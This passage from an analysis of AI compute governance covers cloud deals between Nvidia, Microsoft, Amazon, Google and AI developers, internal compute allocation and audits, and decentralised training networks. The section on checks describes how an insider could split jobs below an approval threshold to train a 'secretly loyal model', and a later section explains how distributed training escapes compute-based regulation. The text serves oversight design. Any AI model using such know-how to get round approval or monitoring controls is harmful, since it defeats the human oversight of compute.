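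Nvidia could transfer control of Slurm to an independent foundation, as Google did with Kubernetes in 2015 and Meta did with PyTorch in 2022. A foundation typically owns the project's name and lets developers from several companies share decisions about the code. Nvidia could still sell support, so it would lose little if it intends to be neutral. But the foundation would need developers from other companies, because if Nvidia kept paying almost everyone who works on Slurm, its priorities would still shape the program, whatever the foundation's rules. Hugging Face would be a much worse fit for a foundation because it is a business that must pay to store and deliver millions of models.

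None of these remedies would stop Nvidia from using scarce chips to sell its other products. Preventing this would require a ban on linking chip allocations to other purchases, and a regulator with access to Nvidia's order book to enforce it. The regulator couldn't rely on customers to report violations, because they would still need Nvidia's chips the following year.

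## AI developers and the companies that run their compute

Nvidia chooses which cloud companies get scarce chips first, and those companies choose which AI developers may rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their computing power from companies that build rival models. Some of those companies also own shares in the developers and sell the developers' models to other businesses. A cloud company in this position earns money when the developer does well, but it could also gain from holding the developer back.

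### How OpenAI left exclusivity behind

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in July 2019, when it invested $1 billion in the company. In January 2025 the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before turning to other providers.

That right lasted nine months. On 28 October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up the right and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) explains that this suited both sides because OpenAI had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would want to finance. OpenAI's new freedom is therefore only partly evidence of its bargaining strength, since Microsoft may not have wanted to build the capacity it gave up the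 right to supply.

Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with AWS. Its other suppliers include the chip designer AMD, which is to provide six gigawatts' worth of accelerators, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised OpenAI.

Under the latest terms, published on 27 April 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and new OpenAI products normally appear on Azure first, but OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). index.vn expects Azure to serve most of OpenAI's cloud demand for the six years the agreement covers. That may be right, but the published terms don't set a minimum share for Azure.

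Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although the licence is no longer exclusive. Hosts don't normally have a licence to their tenants' models.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has spread its computing more widely. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPU accelerators in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025). In April 2026 it promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion in return. It may invest $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones, according to The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic*.

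Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 give newer and larger figures. The table covers five of its biggest suppliers and draws on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Amount | Average per year | Builds rival models? | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
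| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | $37 billion at the full rate | Yes | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in five-year chip leases | $32 billion | No | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Yes | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | $11 billion | Yes | Only if Amazon does the same |
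| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | $6.7 billion | Yes | Only for Microsoft's breach or for capacity it has not delivered |

Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for further TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* puts Anthropic's total commitments at $900.9 billion in the 10 November filing, compared with $657 billion in the earlier press account.

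The contract with the highest annual cost is also the easiest to end. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude. In May Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the contract's short term and might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". If Anthropic needed nine months to replace the capacity, as the developer did in the earlier hypothetical case, 90 days' notice would leave it short of compute for six months.

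SpaceX would lose a lot too, since Anthropic reportedly accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Together with Google, which also rents from SpaceX, the share is more than half, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). By mid-November neither side had reported giving notice. Musk had said he expected SpaceX to keep the capacity rented out, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), though the post it cites is somewhat ambiguous.

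### What the Federal Trade Commission found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC, which enforces competition law, required the five companies to hand over confidential documents, and the report is based on what they submitted up to September 2024. By the time it was published, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had reportedly invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

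The staff found that the hosts had rights to be consulted and to receive exclusive or preferential treatment. Some also had rights that could let them influence the developer through board seats. The developers had to spend a large part of the hosts' investment on the hosts' own clouds, and in exchange they got cheaper computing.

The hosts could receive much more information than an operator needs for billing and repair, including intellectual property, financial results, data on model performance and forecasts of the developer's infrastructure needs. Some agreements let the companies place engineers inside each other's businesses. The staff warned that a host could use this information to build competing products and might become more willing to limit computing for developers other than its partner.

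The report doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law or show that a host misused information. It combines or anonymises many findings to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company holds which right. OpenAI's terms have changed twice since January 2025. Lawyers at Troutman (2025) were unsure how much influence the report would have under an administration with different enforcement priorities.

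Anthropic's filing supports some of the staff's concerns. It describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that these companies handled sales that made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that they can see its prices and commercial terms. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that conflicts of interest could reduce Anthropic's access to compute. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that the harms they describe have happened.

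Amazon and Google have little direct say in how Anthropic runs its business because their shares carry no ordinary voting rights. Their leverage comes mainly from their contracts with Anthropic.

### What the host controls and what the tenant controls

Large developers usually reserve whole clusters for months or years. Control is therefore divided differently between them and the companies that run the clusters than it is for a small customer waiting in a shared queue.

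| Part of the service | What the host can do | What the tenant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and chips | Enter the building, repair machines or switch them off | Rely on the contract, and keep copies elsewhere |
| New capacity | Decide which customer's machines to finish first | Refuse to pay for late machines, if the contract allows |
| Jobs inside the reserved cluster | Little, unless the host runs the scheduler | Set the order and priority of its own jobs |
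| Stored data and models | Read them if it holds the keys | Encrypt them with its own keys |
| Data during a calculation | Possibly copy it from the machine's memory | Use chips that protect it |
| Links between sites | Decide how much traffic each customer may send | Choose which data to send |

A tenant that runs its own scheduler needn't worry that the host will quietly move its jobs down a queue, but it still depends on the host for timely delivery and repairs. A host that finishes its own building in June and the tenant's in September gives itself a three-month lead, and it can probably blame the delay on a late electrical transformer or a shortage of electricians.

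Contracts compensate tenants for late delivery mostly with money. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for a cancelled block, but it would still need the accelerators. When Anthropic runs short, it buys computing for short periods, which typically costs more per unit.

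Encrypting stored files doesn't protect data during a calculation, because ordinary chips have to decrypt the data first, and a host with physical access might copy it then. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's since the H100, can keep data encrypted everywhere except in a protected area of the chip. The tenant then doesn't have to trust the host as much, but has to trust the chip maker more.

Anthropic has started to take more direct control of its compute. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. Anthropic would then no longer reach those chips through a cloud company's account system, though the building's operator could still block physical access to them.

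### Whether several suppliers have shifted bargaining power

Using several compute suppliers has helped developers bargain over new capacity. OpenAI went from one permitted supplier to a free choice of suppliers in less than a year, and Anthropic can train Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so each supplier knows it could lose the next order to another. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory has. He adds that suppliers still need power and permits for much of the contracted capacity.

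Developers have much less bargaining power over capacity they have already bought. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their machines, so it can't credibly threaten to take that business elsewhere before the 2030s. It also told investors that moving its work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Software written for TPUs doesn't run unchanged on Nvidia's chips, and engineers may need months to make it run fast.

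Some of the suppliers also provide the same type of chip. Google and Broadcom both provide TPUs, while SpaceX, Microsoft and the smaller clouds Nscale and Lambda all provide Nvidia accelerators. Anthropic says that TSMC, which makes most of these chips, has at times been unable to meet demand. The hosts also do business with competing developers. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so it could lose either company as a customer and still profit from the other.

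Smaller developers may have lost ground to the leaders. Kailash Nadh, chief technology officer of the Indian brokerage Zerodha, told Financial Express that such partnerships let large companies capture even more of the scarce hardware. Long reservations take machines off the market but also help finance new ones, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Joining distant sites into one pool

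The largest training runs can need more electricity than one site can get. Google and Microsoft have responded by connecting sites, which requires dividing the work in a way that suits the slower links between them.

Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own slice of the data, as groups of chips do within a single hall. The chips inside a site constantly exchange results over fast links, but the sites exchange only their proposed changes to the model, at the end of each step.

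Google reported in December 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and it did so again for Gemini 2.5. In November 2025 Microsoft described a similar design for its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. It connects them with a dedicated network and said it had added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States. Light takes over five milliseconds to travel that far through glass, thousands of times longer than a signal takes to cross a hall, so the sites rarely exchange results.

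They still exchange a lot of data. For the trillion-number model in the earlier example, the changes fill 2,000 gigabytes. If two sites swap them after every step, the transfer takes:

```
2,000 gigabytes × 8 = 16,000 gigabits each way

at    100 gigabits a second:  160 seconds
at 10,000 gigabits a second:  1.6 seconds
```

If a step takes ten seconds of calculation, the slower link leaves the chips idle more than 90% of the time. The faster link leaves them idle at most 14% of the time, and less if the transfer overlaps with the calculation. A company can rent a 100-gigabit line fairly easily, but to get a hundred times that capacity over 700 miles, it usually has to own or lease the fibre itself.

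The private network therefore adds to the advantage of owning chips. A company with 100,000 accelerators at each of two linked sites can put 200,000 on one job. A developer that rents the same number from two rival clouds has two separate pools, probably with different chips. Splitting its business protects the developer from losing all its compute at once, but may limit the size of its largest run. A developer that wants the larger pool must rent it from one owner, as OpenAI can at Fairwater, and that owner decides how much of the pool to keep for its own models. The direct links between clouds that the CMA obtained might reduce this disadvantage if they were fast enough.

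Owning several data centres doesn't guarantee that a company can run them together. SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It then rented the whole site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. Microsoft and Google have published little about how much their own jobs slow down when run across sites, so their advantage is hard to measure.

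### Who gets compute inside a company

A developer that controls its own scheduler has to divide its machines among research, safety work and products. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Accounting rules require companies to separate the cost of serving customers from research, but don't require them to list safety spending separately.

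OpenAI made the best-known public promise about how an AI developer would allocate its compute internally. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

The promise depended heavily on the words "secured to date". Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing for each of the next four years, and its actual supply then tripled every year:

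```
actual supply:          100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units
20% of what it had secured in 2023:     4 × 20 =    80 units (2% of supply)
20% of everything it used:         0.2 × 4,000 =   800 units
```

OpenAI could have kept the promise exactly and still have spent only a fiftieth of its computing on the problem.

By several accounts, the team still got less compute than it was promised. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

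OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. In a letter to US senators that July, OpenAI said the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement concerned a specific research problem, and "safety" can also cover filters that any commercial chatbot needs. OpenAI didn't publish figures that would let outsiders check either version.

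Safety researchers also compete with paying customers for compute. Musk has reportedly told SpaceX's engineers that wasting accelerators is a firing offence, and the company has sidelined internal projects such as its Grok Imagine image generator while it rents capacity to rivals. When outsiders will pay billions for the same machines, a company can see how much revenue it gives up to run each internal experiment. This makes it hard to justify a safety experiment that may prevent harm years from now.

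### A scheduling rule written by AI

Google has let an AI system write part of its orchestration layer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used it to look for a better way for Borg, its data-centre scheduler, to assign jobs to machines.

A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are free, or the other way round, and Borg then can't use what remains. AlphaEvolve's rule scores each machine that has room for a job. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take and *m* the share of its free memory:

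```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

job needs 4 cores and 16 GB

machine 1:  8 free cores, 32 GB free   c = 0.5, m = 0.5   score = −3.0
machine 2: 40 free cores, 20 GB free   c = 0.1, m = 0.8   score ≈ −9.0
```

The scheduler picks machine 1 because it has the higher score, and the job uses half of each resource there. On machine 2, the job would have left 36 cores sharing only 4 gigabytes of memory. This example is made up, but it uses Google's formula.

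Google tested the rule in a simulator with records of past work, then used it across its data centres for more than a year before the announcement. It reported that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average, a large saving for a formula with only four terms. The figure is Google's own measurement, and because the rule deals with cores and memory, it doesn't imply 0.7% more accelerators for training.

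The result shows that an AI system can improve a scheduler that skilled engineers had worked on for years, but it isn't an example of an AI system running the layer. People chose the goal, supplied the test and approved the rule, which then worked as fixed code. The rule chooses a machine for a job but doesn't determine whose job runs. Google said it preferred this rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

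The same method could write rules that divide machines among teams or customers. Whoever wrote the test would then set the allocation policy. A test that rewarded revenue per accelerator could produce a rule that left safety research with too little compute, even though nobody had ordered it. Reviewers might not notice if the rule were thousands of lines long.

### Checks on internal allocation

Logging is the easiest remedy. A scheduler already records who ran each job, when and on how many chips, so a company mainly has to add the purpose and the approver, and keep the record where managers can't edit it. The company could also require a second person to approve large jobs, but the limit has to apply to the total number of chips a person or project is using. If a company with a million accelerators required approval only for single jobs of more than 10,000, an executive who wanted to train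 a secretly loyal model, as in the coup scenarios discussed earlier, could split the work into 20 jobs of 5,000 and use a tenth of the company's machines without a second person's approval.

Board approval works for a few large decisions, such as the yearly division of compute among research, safety and products, or any cut to a public promise. Requiring it would have forced OpenAI to define its 20% promise. Directors can't review daily scheduling, and their approval limits management only if management can't overrule or replace them. At Anthropic, a trust meant to protect the company's public mission elects most of the board. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders collectively hold 50.1% of ordinary votes and, together with employees, can overrule the trust.

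Outside auditors could compare the log with the host's bills, which the developer doesn't write and which show how many accelerators it rented and for how long. If the bills cover 100,000 accelerators and the log covers only 92,000, someone would have to explain how the other 8,000 were used. This would catch missing jobs but not mislabelled ones, because the host can't tell a safety experiment from a product test. To find mislabelled jobs, auditors would need to read code and interview staff. The comparison is harder when a developer has eight suppliers instead of one, and harder still when it operates its own chips.

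Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Anthropic can redact specified confidential information. METR's published work is mostly about what models can do, and an audit of compute would require different records, including the scheduler's logs and priority settings. Developers may resist sharing those records because they reveal research plans. An auditor could publish only the totals for research, safety and products, and any large discrepancy. That would have been enough to settle the argument over OpenAI's promise.

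## Training networks spread over many owners

Every compute pool described so far has an operator that can refuse or delay a job. Several groups are trying to do without one by training models on machines that belong to many different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. They argue that no company could then shut out a developer it disliked. The method works, although the models are small compared with those of OpenAI or Google. It is much less clear that nobody controls these networks, because somebody still has to admit the machines, check their work and update the software.

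### Training with fewer exchanges

In ordinary training, machines exchange their changes to the model after every step. This is impractical over the internet, whose links carry roughly 100 to 1,000 times less data per second than those inside a data centre, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. Ordinary training also stops when one machine fails. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Volunteers' machines would drop out far more often.

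DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, removes most of the exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle that repeats until training ends:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, typically 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is the total change from all 500 steps.
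4. The sites share these changes and average them.
5. A second program, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model, which every site then copies.

If θ stands for the model's parameters and there are *k* sites, the exchange is:

```
average change:    Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ_old − θ_site)
new shared model:  θ_new = outer optimiser(θ_old, Δ)

one parameter, two sites, simplest optimiser:
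site A:     1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10
site B:     1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04
average:    (0.10 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.07
new value:  1.00 − 0.07 = 0.93
```

DiLoCo's own optimiser adds momentum, which means that each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on eight sites with a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing power. When the sites shared changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. Their largest model had 400 million parameters, so the tests did not show whether the method would work at the sizes companies use.

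Later tests showed that training became less efficient as sites were added. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

### Ten billion parameters over the internet

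Suppose several sites are training a model with 10 billion parameters, and each has an internet connection of 1 gigabit a second. They could share two bytes for every parameter after every step, or follow DiLoCo and share one byte for every parameter after every 100 steps:

```
every step:       10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB = 160 gigabits
                  160 seconds a step

every 100 steps:  10 billion × 1 byte = 10 GB = 80 gigabits
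                  80 seconds ÷ 100 = 0.8 seconds a step
```

If a step takes 23 seconds of calculation, the first method leaves the machines idle 87% of the time and the second about 3%.

This simplification ignores that each site has to receive data as well as send it, that every site waits for the slowest connection, and that compressing the changes takes time. It also assumes that a step under DiLoCo is as useful as an ordinary one, which may not be true with many sites.

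These things made a large difference in the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. Its sites shared one byte per parameter every 100 steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, about six times as long as the 80 seconds in the example. Epoch AI puts it at seven minutes. The delay was tolerable because the sites calculated for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

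Consumers typically upload at about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI, so sending the same 10 gigabytes from home would take 22 minutes, a delay that would be harder to tolerate. Most home computers also couldn't hold the model.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on a trillion tokens of text, using up to 112 H100s across 14 nodes. These machines spent about 82% of their time calculating. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the finished model answered 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%.

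Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its better attempts. More than 800 nodes generated attempts while other machines updated the model. A node could work from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow links mattered less. Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the updates. Prime Intellect reported small gains over QwQ-32B in mathematics and coding. It then trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally, which suggests that a single cluster is still easier to use when one is available.

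A group called Covenant AI organised the largest run of 2026, Covenant-72B. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took only 70 seconds to share heavily compressed changes to the model. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly ahead of the 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. The result is impressive for a network of this kind, but LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023.

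Pluralis, another start-up, wanted to include people whose machines are too small to hold a whole model. It divided Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine held one. The stages constantly exchange results, so Pluralis compressed those messages about a hundredfold. Contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run without stopping it.

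| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Participants | Efficiency | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes | 82% of time spent calculating | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 peers at once, at least 70 overall | 94.5% of time spent calculating | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 nodes | 63% as much training per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster | 2.6 × 10²² |

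The last column uses a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Pluralis measured its efficiency differently from the others, so its 63% doesn't mean its machines were idle more than a third of the time.

### How far behind the leading companies

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so the best-known runs of 2026 did little to close the gap. Leading companies have presumably moved further ahead since Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

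Some newer runs are notable mainly for being cheap. A team called Chutes said at a conference in September 2026 that it had spent $6,500 on a run for an 8-billion-parameter model using consumer chips, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). That budget would not pay for much training.

The long-term trend is more favourable. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. If both rates continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because it thinks that engineers can probably solve the bandwidth problem at much larger scales but that finding enough machines will be hard.

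Two older projects give a rough idea of how much computing power and money a network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Running at that rate for 100 days would be enough to train a model like GPT-4, but not a leading model today. Bitcoin miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, which could instead build an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a leading training run by 2025 standards. Miners invested because they could earn money, and several AI networks are trying to attract contributors in the same way by paying them in digital coins.

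### Who runs Bittensor and Gonka

Bittensor is a network of "subnets", each of which pays for a particular kind of work with newly created coins. Covenant AI trained its model on one of these subnets. Gonka also pays contributors in coins, but its founders designed it for inference, so it shows how a large group of owners might govern a compute pool rather than how they might train a model together.

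| Decision | Bittensor | Gonka |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits machines? | In the Covenant-72B run, anyone could apply, and a validator chose up to 20 peers each round | A coordinator verified the first hosts; hosts must keep proving their computing power |
| Who assigns work? | In the Covenant-72B run, the organisers' system assigned each peer a share of the data | The network's rules, which take account of a host's voting weight |
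| Who checks results? | The validator | Other hosts |
| Who changes the network's code? | Any two of three foundation key holders | Hosts, by vote |
| Who can vote? | Nobody outside the key holders, though coin holders influence which subnets get new coins | Hosts, according to their computing power and locked coins |

The validator in the Covenant-72B run had considerable power over the peers because its scores determined whose changes were used and what rewards they received. It tested a peer's change by measuring how well the model predicted small samples of text with and without it. If the change helped more on random text than on the text the peer was supposed to use, the peer got a negative score, because it might have copied someone else's work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted changes each round and the validator used 16.9 of them. Some such test is necessary when strangers can join,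 but whoever sets it controls whose work is used.

During the run, Covenant AI's researchers also lengthened the training schedule when fewer peers took part than they expected, and adjusted the outer optimiser when progress slowed. They did the final training offline, turning the model into a chatbot.

Even fewer people control Bittensor's blockchain, the shared record of its participants and coins. The Opentensor Foundation holds the three keys that control upgrades, and Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that coin holders have no vote on upgrades. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* adds that any two of the keys can approve an upgrade, and that the keyholders are foundation employees whose names are not public. A second body, the Rao Foundation, runs the machines that add entries to the blockchain. In principle, the two foundations could use these powers to exclude a participant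 altogether.

Coin holders once had more say over Bittensor. In December 2024, according to an earlier version of Bittensor's *Governance*, proposals needed approval from more than half of a Senate made up of the participants with the most coins behind them. Bittensor has since removed the Senate, and a replacement was still not in use by mid-2026.

Under the replacement described in Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, the three key holders would vote first, and a proposal would need two of their votes. A group of up to 32 reviewers could then cancel it if at least 51% voted against it. Half the reviewers' seats would go to the largest coin holders and half to the owners of the most highly valued subnets. This would give outsiders a veto they now lack, but any two of the three key holders could still block a proposal, including one to replace them.

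Gonka's rules divide power more widely. Hosts vote on upgrades and on which models to add. Coin holders who contribute no machines have no vote, according to Gonka. Hosts also check each other's proofs of computing power. According to Gonka's *Voting on proposals*, a host that fails this check loses its vote and its place among the active hosts.

Money still matters, because only 20% of the voting weight a host earns from its computing power counts automatically. Gonka says the host must lock up coins to use the rest. A host with 1,000 units of computing power and no locked coins would have 200 votes, fewer than a host with 300 units and enough locked coins. Gonka Data Base's *Glossary of terms* says voting weight also affects which hosts get work and rewards. A large host could therefore earn the coins it needs to stay influential.

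Gonka's project team can also have more votes than its machines alone would give it. Gonka's *Voting power eligibility* says that the team operates a small set of validators, called Genesis Guardians, whose voting power gets a temporary boost. The boost is meant to protect a young network from a hostile takeover, which is a reasonable aim, and its size has changed over time.

Training runs that don't use a coin also have gatekeepers. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which runs the Psyche training network, admitted only approved participants to their runs, according to Lidin and colleagues, who present open participation as an advantage of their own work. In the Pluralis-8B run, every machine had to be admitted by one program, the Authorizer, which checked its software and assigned it a stage of the model, although Avraham and colleagues write that "no single entity owns or orchestrates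 the cluster."

Pluralis also hosted the service that saved the model's progress. A company that saves every stage of a model can normally assemble the whole model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no single party ever has it.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Later in 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, although its model was the network's best advertisement. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralisation theatre" and said its co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more control than the public believed. He accused Steeves's side of suspending the supply of new coins to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away its moderators' rights and selling coins to pressure it during the dispute. According to BTC-Echo's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German news report, nobody had independently confirmed these claims. The price of Bittensor's coin fell about 18%.

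If the claim about the coins is true, a developer can be excluded without anyone interfering with the machines. The peers would still own their accelerators and could keep training without pay, but most would probably leave for paid work. Covenant AI would then be in much the same position as a cloud customer whose provider closes its account.

Large coin holders could have a similar effect. On Bittensor, people who commit their coins to a subnet help determine how many new coins it receives. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) sets out to measure how concentrated these holdings are, partly by calculating the fraction of wallets that would have to collude to control a majority in each subnet. If 5 of 100 wallets each had 11% of the coins, those five would control 55%. Only the key holders can rewrite the software under the current rules, but the five could deprive a subnet of money. The planned reviewers'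 seats would give the largest holders influence over the software too.

### What many owners can protect against

A network spread over many owners can make a developer safer even if the network has leaders, because the developer has somewhere to go when Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refuse it. Gonka's founders make this argument in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026). They say that a network doesn't have to beat the largest clouds, because its existence makes those clouds "optional" and limits how much power any of them can have.

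This is more convincing for inference than for training, because a request to a finished model can run on one machine or a small cluster, so distance matters much less. But Gonka is far too small to serve the largest customers. Its founders told U.Today (*$50 Million Fundraising, ChatGPT Competition and Decentralized AI*) that it had gathered the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s within months of its launch in August 2025. That is less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power.

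Publishing the finished model may protect more people than spreading out the training does. Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, so neither Bittensor nor Covenant AI can now take it away. Meta achieved the same result with Llama models that it trained in its own data centres. Pluralis, by contrast, is developing models that nobody can extract from the network, so that contributors can charge for access. Users of such a model would depend on whoever governs the network.

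Dissatisfied members can also fork Bittensor, because its code is open source. But the new version's coins would be worth little until other people wanted them, which would make it hard to attract machines. In this respect a network that pays in coins is more like Swift than like an ordinary compute pool, because its appeal depends on who else belongs to it.

Distributed training also depends on whoever owns or rents out the hardware. Covenant AI's peers each needed a server with eight B200s, which costs several hundred thousand dollars and is usually kept in a data centre. A peer that rents its server from a cloud company can lose it if the company closes the account. The run would survive the loss of one peer, but might not survive if several large cloud companies banned this use at once.

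### Stopping a dangerous run

The feature supporters value most worries people who want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats community training over the internet as a challenge to regulation that relies on compute being easy to detect. A rule that makes cloud companies check who rents a large cluster could miss a training run divided among 20 renters. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, such networks limit which models a government can regulate.

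For now, the models are too weak for this to be a serious gap. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the same view. The runs are also fairly easy to observe. Covenant AI could count its participants from Bittensor's public blockchain, while a company training a model in its own data centre can keep almost everything private.

Current networks are also easier to stop than their supporters suggest. Pluralis could have turned off the Authorizer, which would have kept new machines from replacing those that left. In the Covenant-72B run, every peer uploaded its changes to storage run by one American company, Cloudflare, so a court order could have halted the exchanges until the organisers found another provider. Bittensor's key holders can pause the whole blockchain.

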